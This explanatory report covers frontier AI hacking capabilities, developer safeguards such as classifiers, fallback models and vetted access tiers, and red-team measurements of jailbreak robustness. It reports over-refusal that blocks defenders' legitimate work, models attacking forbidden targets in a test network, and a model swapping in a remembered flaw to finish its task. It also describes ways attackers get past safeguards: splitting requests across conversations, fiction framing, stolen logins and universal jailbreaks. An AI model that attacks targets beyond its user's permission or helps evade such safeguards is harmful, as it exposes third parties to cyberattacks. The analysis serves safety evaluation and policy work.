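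Astra's most striking result was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI reports it achieved even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a short description, the vulnerable code and the fix, and tries to build an exploit. Graders award credit for up to 16 steps along the way, and full credit if any of five attempts lets the model run code of its choice.

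This is only a start toward meeting the threshold. The flaws weren't zero-days, they all came from one piece of software, and the test left out much of the protection around a real browser. Astra may also have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that to run its code. Either flaw would serve an attacker, but a tester needs to know which one the model used to judge whether it can devise new exploits.

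OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after the cut-off for Astra's training data. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in its exploits. Remembered exploits can't explain this result, and finding zero-days is the kind of ability the threshold describes. But the test covered only one program, and OpenAI ran it with the access it gives to vetted defenders, so ordinary users could not expect the same help.

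The most important tests involved a complete browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in each, then supervised without offering ideas. The model had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of the task. After 29 hours, it had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

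These tests meet most of the first condition, since Astra found new flaws in real, hardened systems and exploited them without expert guidance. Experts did ask the model to switch to the official release, but this changed only the target and left the method to the model. The operating-system exploit also has a practical limit, because an attacker would first need some access to the machine. The main difficulty is that the condition requires "many" systems, and two are hardly enough to meet it.

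OpenAI's other tests, and Irregular's, covered more kinds of software:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software similar to what OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber | Break the security of real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
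| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a long attack with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges | Evade defences | 51% | 52% |

All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days, and in FrontierCyber Astra found new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and databases. These findings help support the "many" part of the threshold. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The browser exploit, for example, worked with the content sandbox switched off. OpenAI may have got a stronger result because it let so many subagents work for more than a day, or the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". If OpenAI's greater effort explains the difference, Irregular's results show how easily an outside tester could underestimate a model.

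The second condition has less support. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, but the testers wrote the scenarios, and completing them doesn't establish that the model's strategies are novel. Astra also made almost no progress on evasion, which matters a good deal against a bank with a team watching its network. But a model only has to meet one of the two conditions.

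On a strict reading, the published evidence falls somewhat short of "many hardened real-world critical systems". Outsiders can't check how critical the systems are, because OpenAI withheld the product names and exploit details while some systems may remain unpatched. OpenAI's conclusion still seems right. Once a model has broken into a current browser and an operating system within two days each, it would be reckless to wait for another dozen examples before strengthening the safeguards.

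### How long will inability arguments last?

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) predicts that inability arguments "will likely no longer be viable for the most capable frontier systems". The prediction is about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, not about users asking for harmful help. The paper cites the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's models showed in the Hugging Face break-in, but it makes the prediction only briefly and does not test it.

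Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for Gemini 2.5. DeepMind had argued that the model couldn't scheme well enough to cause severe harm inside Google. Barrett and colleagues imagined a robotics company relying on this argument while using the model to write code. They found that the argument assumed DeepMind's own oversight of the model, which a customer doesn't get, so it depended on controlling the model rather than on the model's inability to cause harm. It also compared the model with human performance, although a model might get round oversight by methods no human would use.

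The evidence on misuse supports their expectation for hacking. OpenAI has retired the internal capture-the-flag exercises it used to judge whether a model was High, because they had become too easy. The 2024 template relied on similar exercises. A developer could write harder ones, but a model that exploits zero-days in a current browser will probably pass any test clearly easier than a serious attack.

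Inability arguments can still work for other thresholds. OpenAI relies on them when it says that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. The same model can need refusal to prevent one kind of harm while being unable to cause another. Barrett and colleagues point out that a genuine inability case would be very useful to companies that build products on someone else's model, because it would hold regardless of what controls those companies had.

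### Declaring it too early or too late

A developer who can't be certain has to decide how much suspicion is enough. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, C the cost of stronger safeguards if it hasn't, and D the harm they would prevent, after subtracting their cost, if it has. Acting is worthwhile when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × C, or:

p > C / (C + D)

Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million and necessary ones would prevent $5 billion of harm. The developer should then strengthen safeguards once the probability that the model has crossed the line exceeds about 1 per cent. Real estimates of the harm are very uncertain, but whenever the possible harm is much larger than the cost of preventing it, the developer should often strengthen safeguards for a model that has probably not crossed the line.

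Acting early still causes problems, many of them for people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to security. In biology, overcautious safeguards can keep scientists from getting answers to ordinary questions. Acting early also has a political drawback. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its public case. If companies announce every suspected crossing as a real one, people may pay less attention when a model does cross a threshold.

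Acting late is worse partly because safeguards take time to build. The METR post estimates that recent classifiers for biological and similar weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. It recommends starting to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, and treats when they must work reliably as a separate decision. Early use also gives a developer time to learn which harmless requests the safeguards block.

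A developer can accept more risk while it waits for better evidence if it can tighten the safeguards later. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do this when a trial gives worrying results, so a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A company that publishes the weights cannot tighten the safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded. Ambiguous test results that justify releasing a closed model with extra safeguards may therefore be a reason not to release an open-weight model.

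## What safeguards does crossing the line bring, and who is let past them?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 despite rating it Critical for hacking, but the rating affected what different people could do with it. At launch, the public version would check code for security flaws but not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to let approved security workers do more. Anthropic also sells its strongest models with heavy safeguards to the public and with lighter ones to people it has vetted.

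### The path of one harmful request

Suppose a criminal opens an ordinary account, gives a model the address of a payment company's server, and asks it to find a way in. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as safeguards against this kind of misuse. OpenAI has measures of each kind too, but developers combine them differently.

A classifier may screen a request before the main model answers. Its developer trains it on examples of harmful and harmless requests, and it scores each new one. If the score is above a chosen cut-off, the main model never responds. A plea that would get the main model to help may have no effect on the classifier, which only sorts requests.

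Choosing the cut-off is hard because attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million security-related requests arrive in a day and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would block 99 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. A higher cut-off would block fewer legitimate requests but let more malicious ones through.

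If the request gets past the classifier, the main model may still refuse it. The model can use the whole conversation, including any reason the user gives for wanting to enter the server, but it usually can't check that reason. For example, the spies who used Claude in 2025 said they worked for a security company. OpenAI has trained Astra to decline a broader range of ambiguous requests from users already flagged as potentially high-risk.

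If the model starts to comply, a classifier can check the reply as it is generated. This helps when a criminal has disguised the request, for example as a puzzle or a piece of fiction, because a working exploit is recognisable whatever the question was. Another kind of classifier monitors the main model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. A developer can record this activity during known attacks and during harmless work, then train a small program to tell the two apart. Rewording a request may change this activity much less than it changes the text. The check also needs little extra computing, because the main model has already done most of it.

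A model that can run commands may do harm without writing anything alarming to the user, but a monitor that reads those commands can catch a break-in that began with an innocent-sounding request. Whenever the public uses Astra with tools, OpenAI monitors for signs that the model itself is misbehaving. OpenAI says its safeguards also include monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity.

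The criminal could instead split the job across several conversations, asking about the server's software in one and a known flaw in that software in another. Each conversation might look harmless, so someone has to review them together. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days on that model and others as capable. Anthropic wants the records partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It says it will not train models on them, will log every time an employee looks at them, and will delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. A company with secret source code may still be reluctant to leave it on Anthropic's computers for a month.

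Investigators who find an attack afterwards can ban the account and use what they learn to improve the classifiers. Their response may come too late for the payment company, as it did for the victims of the extortionist and the spies in 2025. A banned criminal can also try to open a new account, but this is harder if the developer checks identity documents.

### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

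When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of the usual error message or refusal. The user is told about the switch. The same happens with suspected distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model, which might then be released without safeguards.

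A criminal whose request triggers the switch is then talking to Opus 4.8, which is less capable than Fable 5. Even if the criminal persuades it to cooperate, it can give only the help that Opus 4.8 is capable of. For requests that the classifiers catch, Anthropic therefore relies on the model being less able to help, instead of on a refusal.

But if the classifiers miss the request, Fable 5 itself responds, and only its refusal training and the later checks remain. An attacker can also learn from the switch that a particular wording has failed, which could help with the next attempt.

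The weaker model also has to be weak enough to keep the expected loss tolerable. In the earlier example, there were 10,000 attempts a year, each success caused a $10 million loss, and the tolerable limit was $1 million a year. Suppose the classifiers catch every attempt and pass them all to the weaker model, but 1 in 10,000 succeeds with its help. The expected loss is then $10 million a year, ten times the limit. Anthropic could fairly defend Fable 5 by replying that Opus 4.8 was already available to everyone, so passing a request to it adds no new danger. But whether the harm Opus 4.8 can do is tolerable depends on that model's own safeguards.

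Anthropic had earlier suggested a simpler version of this arrangement, advising software developers to have their programs automatically retry harmless requests on the older Sonnet 4 when filters blocked them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Fable 5, Anthropic does the switching itself.

The fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive for the user. Somebody with a harmless question about a computer virus still gets an answer from a good model, so Anthropic can flag far more requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than its other models, and in biology and chemistry it diverted most requests. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-funded attackers might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work.

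In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Anthropic ran these tests with the fallback turned off, so flagged requests got no answer. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards, so the tests show that the classifiers cover the right kinds of work but not whether they can withstand a determined attacker.

### Why finding a flaw looks like an attack

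A security engineer at the payment company might make almost the same request as the criminal. To find a flaw, both have to read the code, guess where it mishandles unusual input, and try inputs until something breaks. The engineer will often want a working exploit as well, because it proves the flaw is real, shows how much damage it could do, and helps the company decide what to fix first. After the repair, the engineer can run the exploit again to confirm it no longer works.

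A model can find flaws without being able to exploit them reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox but could hardly ever turn them into exploits, whereas Mythos Preview often could. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the overlap when it says that finding a flaw takes "the exact same reasoning" as writing an exploit for it. Because the two abilities differ, a developer can let the public look for flaws while blocking exploits, roughly as OpenAI did with Astra. But a list of unfixed flaws is still valuable to an attacker who can write exploits or has another tool that can.

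Anthropic classes ransomware and the mass theft of data as prohibited uses because they have almost no defensive purpose. According to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier account of Anthropic's rules, these uses stayed blocked even for people who applied for an exemption through the ordinary form. Anthropic lets every user review code for security, fix known problems, sort through security alerts and look for flaws in their own source code. Its classifiers may interrupt work that falls between these two groups, such as analysing malicious software or checking that an exploit works.

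Even a rule that lets users examine only their own code is hard to enforce, because people can present open-source or stolen code as their own. Developers have therefore turned to checking who the user is.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public. In April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own software for flaws before criminals had an equally capable model. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

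Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, along with suppliers whose software many others rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

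This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool. If one supplier fixes its code, thousands of customers benefit, including many that could never have used the model themselves. This approach does less for a hospital whose weakness is an old server nobody has updated, since the supplier may have fixed the flaw years ago.

In the same announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic said it had not yet put Mythos-level abilities on general release because that would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. Yet within a week it launched Fable 5, a model of that class, and said its safeguards were robust enough for general release.

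The two statements are hard to reconcile, but precision may explain part of the difference. On 2 June Anthropic stressed that it was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it released with Fable 5 were deliberately imprecise. They sent requests on whole subjects to a weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that they were stricter than it would have liked. This let it release the model without first solving the problem of telling defenders from attackers.

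### One model sold as two

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same day and at the same price. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted and was at first available only to Glasswing partners. A US government order soon forced Anthropic to suspend access to both for a time.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are equally capable of attacking the payment company's server. Users can get different things from them because of the classifiers and Anthropic's decision about who may have which version. Someone who steals a Mythos 5 partner's login bypasses both the classifiers and the access restriction.

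Anthropic can also lift safeguards for one subject at a time. It planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the hacking safeguards still in place. Drug researchers don't need exploits, and keeping the hacking safeguards limits the damage if a researcher is dishonest or loses control of the account.

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had exempted individual security professionals from some of the blocks. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, describes the three resulting levels of access. Defence access is for companies, public bodies and universities that watch for attacks and analyse flaws. Red-team access also covers simulated attacks, but restricts work that could cause large-scale damage. Special access is for a few organisations that test the protections of critical systems,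 including power grids, air traffic and interbank payment networks. Existing Glasswing partners moved to special access automatically. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet new applicants for it.

Everyone else gets models with safeguards that "block most cyber work", as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) puts it. An engineer at a payment company who wants to test its defences would therefore need to apply.

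### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's programme was first called Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of a security product named Daybreak. It has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red is for simulated attacks and advanced research into flaws, and includes models OpenAI has trained specially for hacking.

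When the tiers began, Blue removed the separate programs that screened requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusal training in place. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each would carry out a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together:

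| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening programs made almost no difference on these requests, because Sol refused nearly all of them anyway. Nearly all of the change came from retraining the model. Sol's screening programs and refusal training evidently blocked largely the same requests, at least when nobody was trying to trick the model. Blue may make a larger difference to everyday defensive work, which this test did not cover.

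Approved customers mostly gained a model that would do hacking work rather than refuse it, since the specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was not clearly better at hacking than Sol. It did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, ExploitGym. On the harder ExploitBench, Sol with Blue access did better under the standard step limit. Sol was also better at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

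OpenAI has since required more vetting for its stronger models. This is how OpenAI described the arrangement in late November 2026, with "reduced" meaning fewer refusals:

| Models | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced |
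| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

A defender with Blue access therefore faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as the public does. This rule follows from the earlier formula, because approving someone by mistake does more harm when the model is more capable.

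Applicants have to prove their identity, secure their accounts and make legal declarations about how they will use the model. Since September, individuals in the programme have also had to use hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password useless by itself. The lighter safeguards apply only when someone turns them on for a particular request. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. OpenAI still monitors them, and some blocks remain even with Red.

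These checks would make the 2025 spies' lie harder to tell. Anyone can type a false claim into a chat, but a false application needs a plausible company, documents and a name on a legal declaration. A state intelligence service could probably supply all of these, though an ordinary fraudster might not be able to. Vetting also can't confirm that an approved tester has permission to attack each new target, so monitoring still matters after approval.

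### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits a researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI restricted access to the model because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. By default, requests from customers' own programs must come from networks OpenAI has approved, so a stolen password is of little use on an outsider's computer.

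GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks, but the testing company Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*). If Irregular is right, the public already has a model with much of the same skill, and the main difference between ordinary Astra users and GPT-6 Cyber customers is the safeguards they face.

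A model that rarely refuses needs some other limit on what it attacks. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI built an exercise that gives a model a difficult task on a network full of easy but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked forbidden targets in 5.51 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 per cent. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it saw no such attacks by GPT-6 Cyber.

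That is a large improvement on a test modelled on a known failure. But it addresses a model straying from its user's instructions, and doesn't protect against an approved user who names a target they don't have permission to attack. OpenAI relies on its vetting and monitoring to guard against that.

The benefit to defenders can be large. An early search of Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity, and Mozilla has fixed many of them. Google also gave defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September, so by autumn 2026 all three leading American developers were favouring vetted security workers in some way.

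### What the safeguards cost defenders

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards diverted fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The rate could be much higher for the people most affected, such as security workers and biologists. If they accounted for 30 of every 1,000 sessions, the safeguards could divert all of their sessions and still divert only 3 per cent overall.

By August, many defenders were getting frequent refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). One user describes such a block in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Claude Code would not continue, and its error message linked to the application form for the Cyber Verification Program. The user applied and was approved a few days later.

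Others had no form to fill in. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a customer complains that Anthropic's safeguards were stopping most of their prompts. Anthropic told the customer to apply through Cursor, but Cursor didn't yet offer a way to do so. A reply said the option was coming, first for enterprise teams. Individual complaints like these show how a legitimate user can get stuck between two companies, but not how common the problem is.

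The developers accept that they are blocking legitimate work. Anthropic says it chose broad safeguards so that it could release Fable 5 quickly, and that it intends to narrow them. OpenAI mainly replies that people who need more access can apply for it. It said that GPT-5.5 with trusted access could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work, and that only riskier jobs, such as simulated attacks, needed anything more specialised.

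Defenders' stronger complaint is that attackers don't have to apply to anyone. A criminal can use an open-weight model with its refusals removed, whereas the best American models would not help Hugging Face analyse the July break-in. Restrictions on American models still deny attackers the strongest tools while those models are ahead. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Once that happens, blocking defenders' requests will do much less to slow attackers but will hinder defenders as much as before.

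### Who gets to be a trusted defender?

O'Shei objects that vetting favours companies that can afford expensive contracts, although their products depend on open-source software maintained by people with no security budget. Those maintainers will have to deal with the reports that other people's AI tools generate, whether or not they can use a comparable model themselves.

Both developers have tried to help. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, though not ordinarily for Red. In October Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, so maintainers can get the findings without Anthropic having to trust them with the model. The scans are a good way to find flaws, but they don't give maintainers time to repair them. Glasswing partners found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, as 정 reports, and about 33,000 were high-risk. Anthropic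 said in October that cyber risk had still not fallen enough.

Nationality may also affect who gets in. Glasswing's early members were largely American, which worried foreign central banks, and the June expansion only partly changed that. The US government now helps vet new applicants for Anthropic's special access, so a foreign bank that wants to test its payment network depends on another country's approval. The US has a legitimate interest in keeping such a tool from hostile states, but a bank in a friendly country has no obvious way to challenge a refusal.

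Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced tools. Access on that scale would weaken the protection vetting provides. Suppose that each year a criminal gains access through 1 in 1,000 approved organisations, by stealing a login or bribing an employee. This would happen about once every five years with 200 approved organisations, but 200 times a year with 200,000.

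Tiers reduce this problem by giving the largest group the fewest exemptions. A university with defence access can analyse malicious software, but an intruder who steals its login still can't use it to attack a power grid. However, some organisations will be in too low a tier when they most need help. A company that discovers an intruder on its network can't wait several days for approval. It would need to have applied beforehand, and a small firm with no security staff is unlikely to have done so.

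## How strong must the safeguards be, and how strong are they?

Anthropic thinks that probably no AI model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. A developer that wants to release a dangerous model therefore has to argue that a few jailbreaks can get past its safeguards without causing too much harm, and then find out how many get through. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise holds that once a model has dangerous capabilities, the case for deploying it has to rest on measures that prevent misuse.

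### What developers count as strong enough

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took this to mean that the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from using the model for the kinds of hacking described in the Critical threshold. It strengthened the model's refusal training, checked that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer worked, and had people and automated attackers look for new ones. On 1 September 2026, while a new round of this red-teaming was still under way, OpenAI announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. It didn't say what failure rate would have made them inadequate, so although outsiders can see that the safeguards improved, they can't tell how close Astra came to failing the test.

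When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, its policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company says it could not turn this into a numerical target because no real-world statistics exist on how often AI helps people make such weapons. It decided instead to identify the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected a stricter reading, under which the safeguards would have to be 100 per cent effective or cover very unlikely routes too, because the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits.

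The argument depends on Anthropic's expectation that a novice would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. A trick that works for one question would not be enough. The novice would need a universal jailbreak that also leaves the answers detailed and accurate. Such jailbreaks were easy to find online for most models in 2025. Anthropic uses classifiers that make them much harder to produce, and it pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting one. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets, so it can retrain the classifiers when a jailbreak appears. Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

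The number Anthropic committed to is not very reassuring. One day in ten is about 37 days a year, and one in five is 73. A patient attacker could save up questions for those days. Anthropic's argument is strongest if the attacker has to ask a question, try something in the laboratory, and come back with the next problem. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might instead get a good plan quickly and carry it out without the model, and says it is harder to be sure of its protection in that case. Anthropic did not design these safeguards to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions.

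The same reasoning is much less reassuring about hacking, where the model can do the work itself. One of OpenAI's models took over the Zero Energy practice network in a little over five hours, so a criminal with a jailbreak that worked for one day would have had more than enough time for a similar attack.

### From red-team hours to residual risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to replace words like "significant" and "sufficiently" with an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. They imagine an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice works alone, has less than $30,000, and spends at least two weeks on the attempt.

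The developer first sets a limit on the harm the assistant may add in a year, measured in deaths or money. Experts then write a set of requests covering the help a novice would need. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to these requests, in any order and with any resources a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks sold on the black market. Graders compare each answer with what the unguarded model would have given. This gives the developer a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests the assistant had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

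Account bans need a separate test. The developer lets its red-teamers keep their accounts, because if it kept banning them, they would spend their time opening new ones and find fewer jailbreaks. Instead, each time the developer would have banned a red-teamer, it adds hours to the red-teamer's total time. A second team works out how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

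Combining the curves gives E(r), the time someone needs to spend evading the safeguards to fulfil r requests. If a user of the unguarded model would make Q requests a week, r requests would take r/Q weeks. With the safeguards in place, the same progress takes:

r/Q + E(r)

In this model, safeguards protect people by wasting an attacker's time. Someone who never gave up would eventually get as far as with the unguarded model, but most people do give up. The developer therefore asks experts how long people would persist, how many would try, and how much damage each success would do. The expected harm in a year is:

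a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, f(t) describes how many people stop after time t, and p(t) is the chance that they have succeeded by then. The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year make an attempt and each success does $100 million of damage. Ninety of them give up after 10 weeks and ten persist for 30. Each week of useful help from the guarded model takes another two weeks of evading its safeguards, so the people who persist for 30 weeks get only 10 weeks of help, and those who give up after 10 weeks get too little to succeed.

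| Situation | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 30 weeks | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0 | 0.1% | $1 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | $140 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0 | 1% | $10 million |

The safeguards reduce the assistant's added damage from $139 million to $9 million a year. All of the remaining damage comes from the ten most persistent people. A limit of $10 million would narrowly allow the developer to release the model. But if somebody published a jailbreak that took no time to use, E(r) would fall to zero and the added damage would return to $139 million.

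Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release. They also simulate what happens if the safeguards suddenly stop working. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because people need time to use the help that becomes available. A developer that fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month would act in time.

The method requires a developer to say in advance what evidence would count against releasing a model, which neither OpenAI's wording nor Anthropic's does. The numbers it produces are much less trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and admit that some of its assumptions are false, such as that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Developers can make cautious choices to allow for such errors, but too much caution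 produces false alarms.

Hacking is again the difficult case. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or when the harm comes quickly. They leave fast-moving threats for future work. Allowing a month to respond is reasonable when a project takes half a year in a laboratory, but a ransomware gang could attack several companies in a month. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since arranged to respond to newly reported jailbreaks at any hour, which fits the speed of the threat better.

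### How long does it take to find a jailbreak?

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of red-team effort. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system with one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's replies. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an early study, 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the system. None found a universal jailbreak that made it answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

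Anthropic then opened a similar system to the public and asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. At least 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Anthropic deployed Opus 4 with smaller classifiers than the ones in these tests and set them to raise fewer false alarms. It warned that they might be less robust as a result.

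The early system also used 23 per cent more computing power and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, which affects many people when a company has millions of users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to reduce both and strengthen the system. The final version monitors the main model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a separate classifier. Red-teamers tried to get four systems to answer eight questions about weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

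| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading requests and replies together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

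The cost has fallen about 29-fold from the previous generation. Cunningham and colleagues advertise a fortyfold saving, but that is relative to the most expensive system in the table. The lower cost also matters for safety, because a company under commercial pressure is less likely to switch off a safeguard that costs almost nothing.

The gain in robustness is less certain. The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four. If the true rate had not changed, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools.

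Even a successful jailbreak may make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of jailbreak on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and to 32 per cent with the other. They don't find this very reassuring, because the large gap between the two suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

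Government testers have been more successful than participants in Anthropic's bounty program. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the older one to answer requests about biological misuse, using a flaw that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

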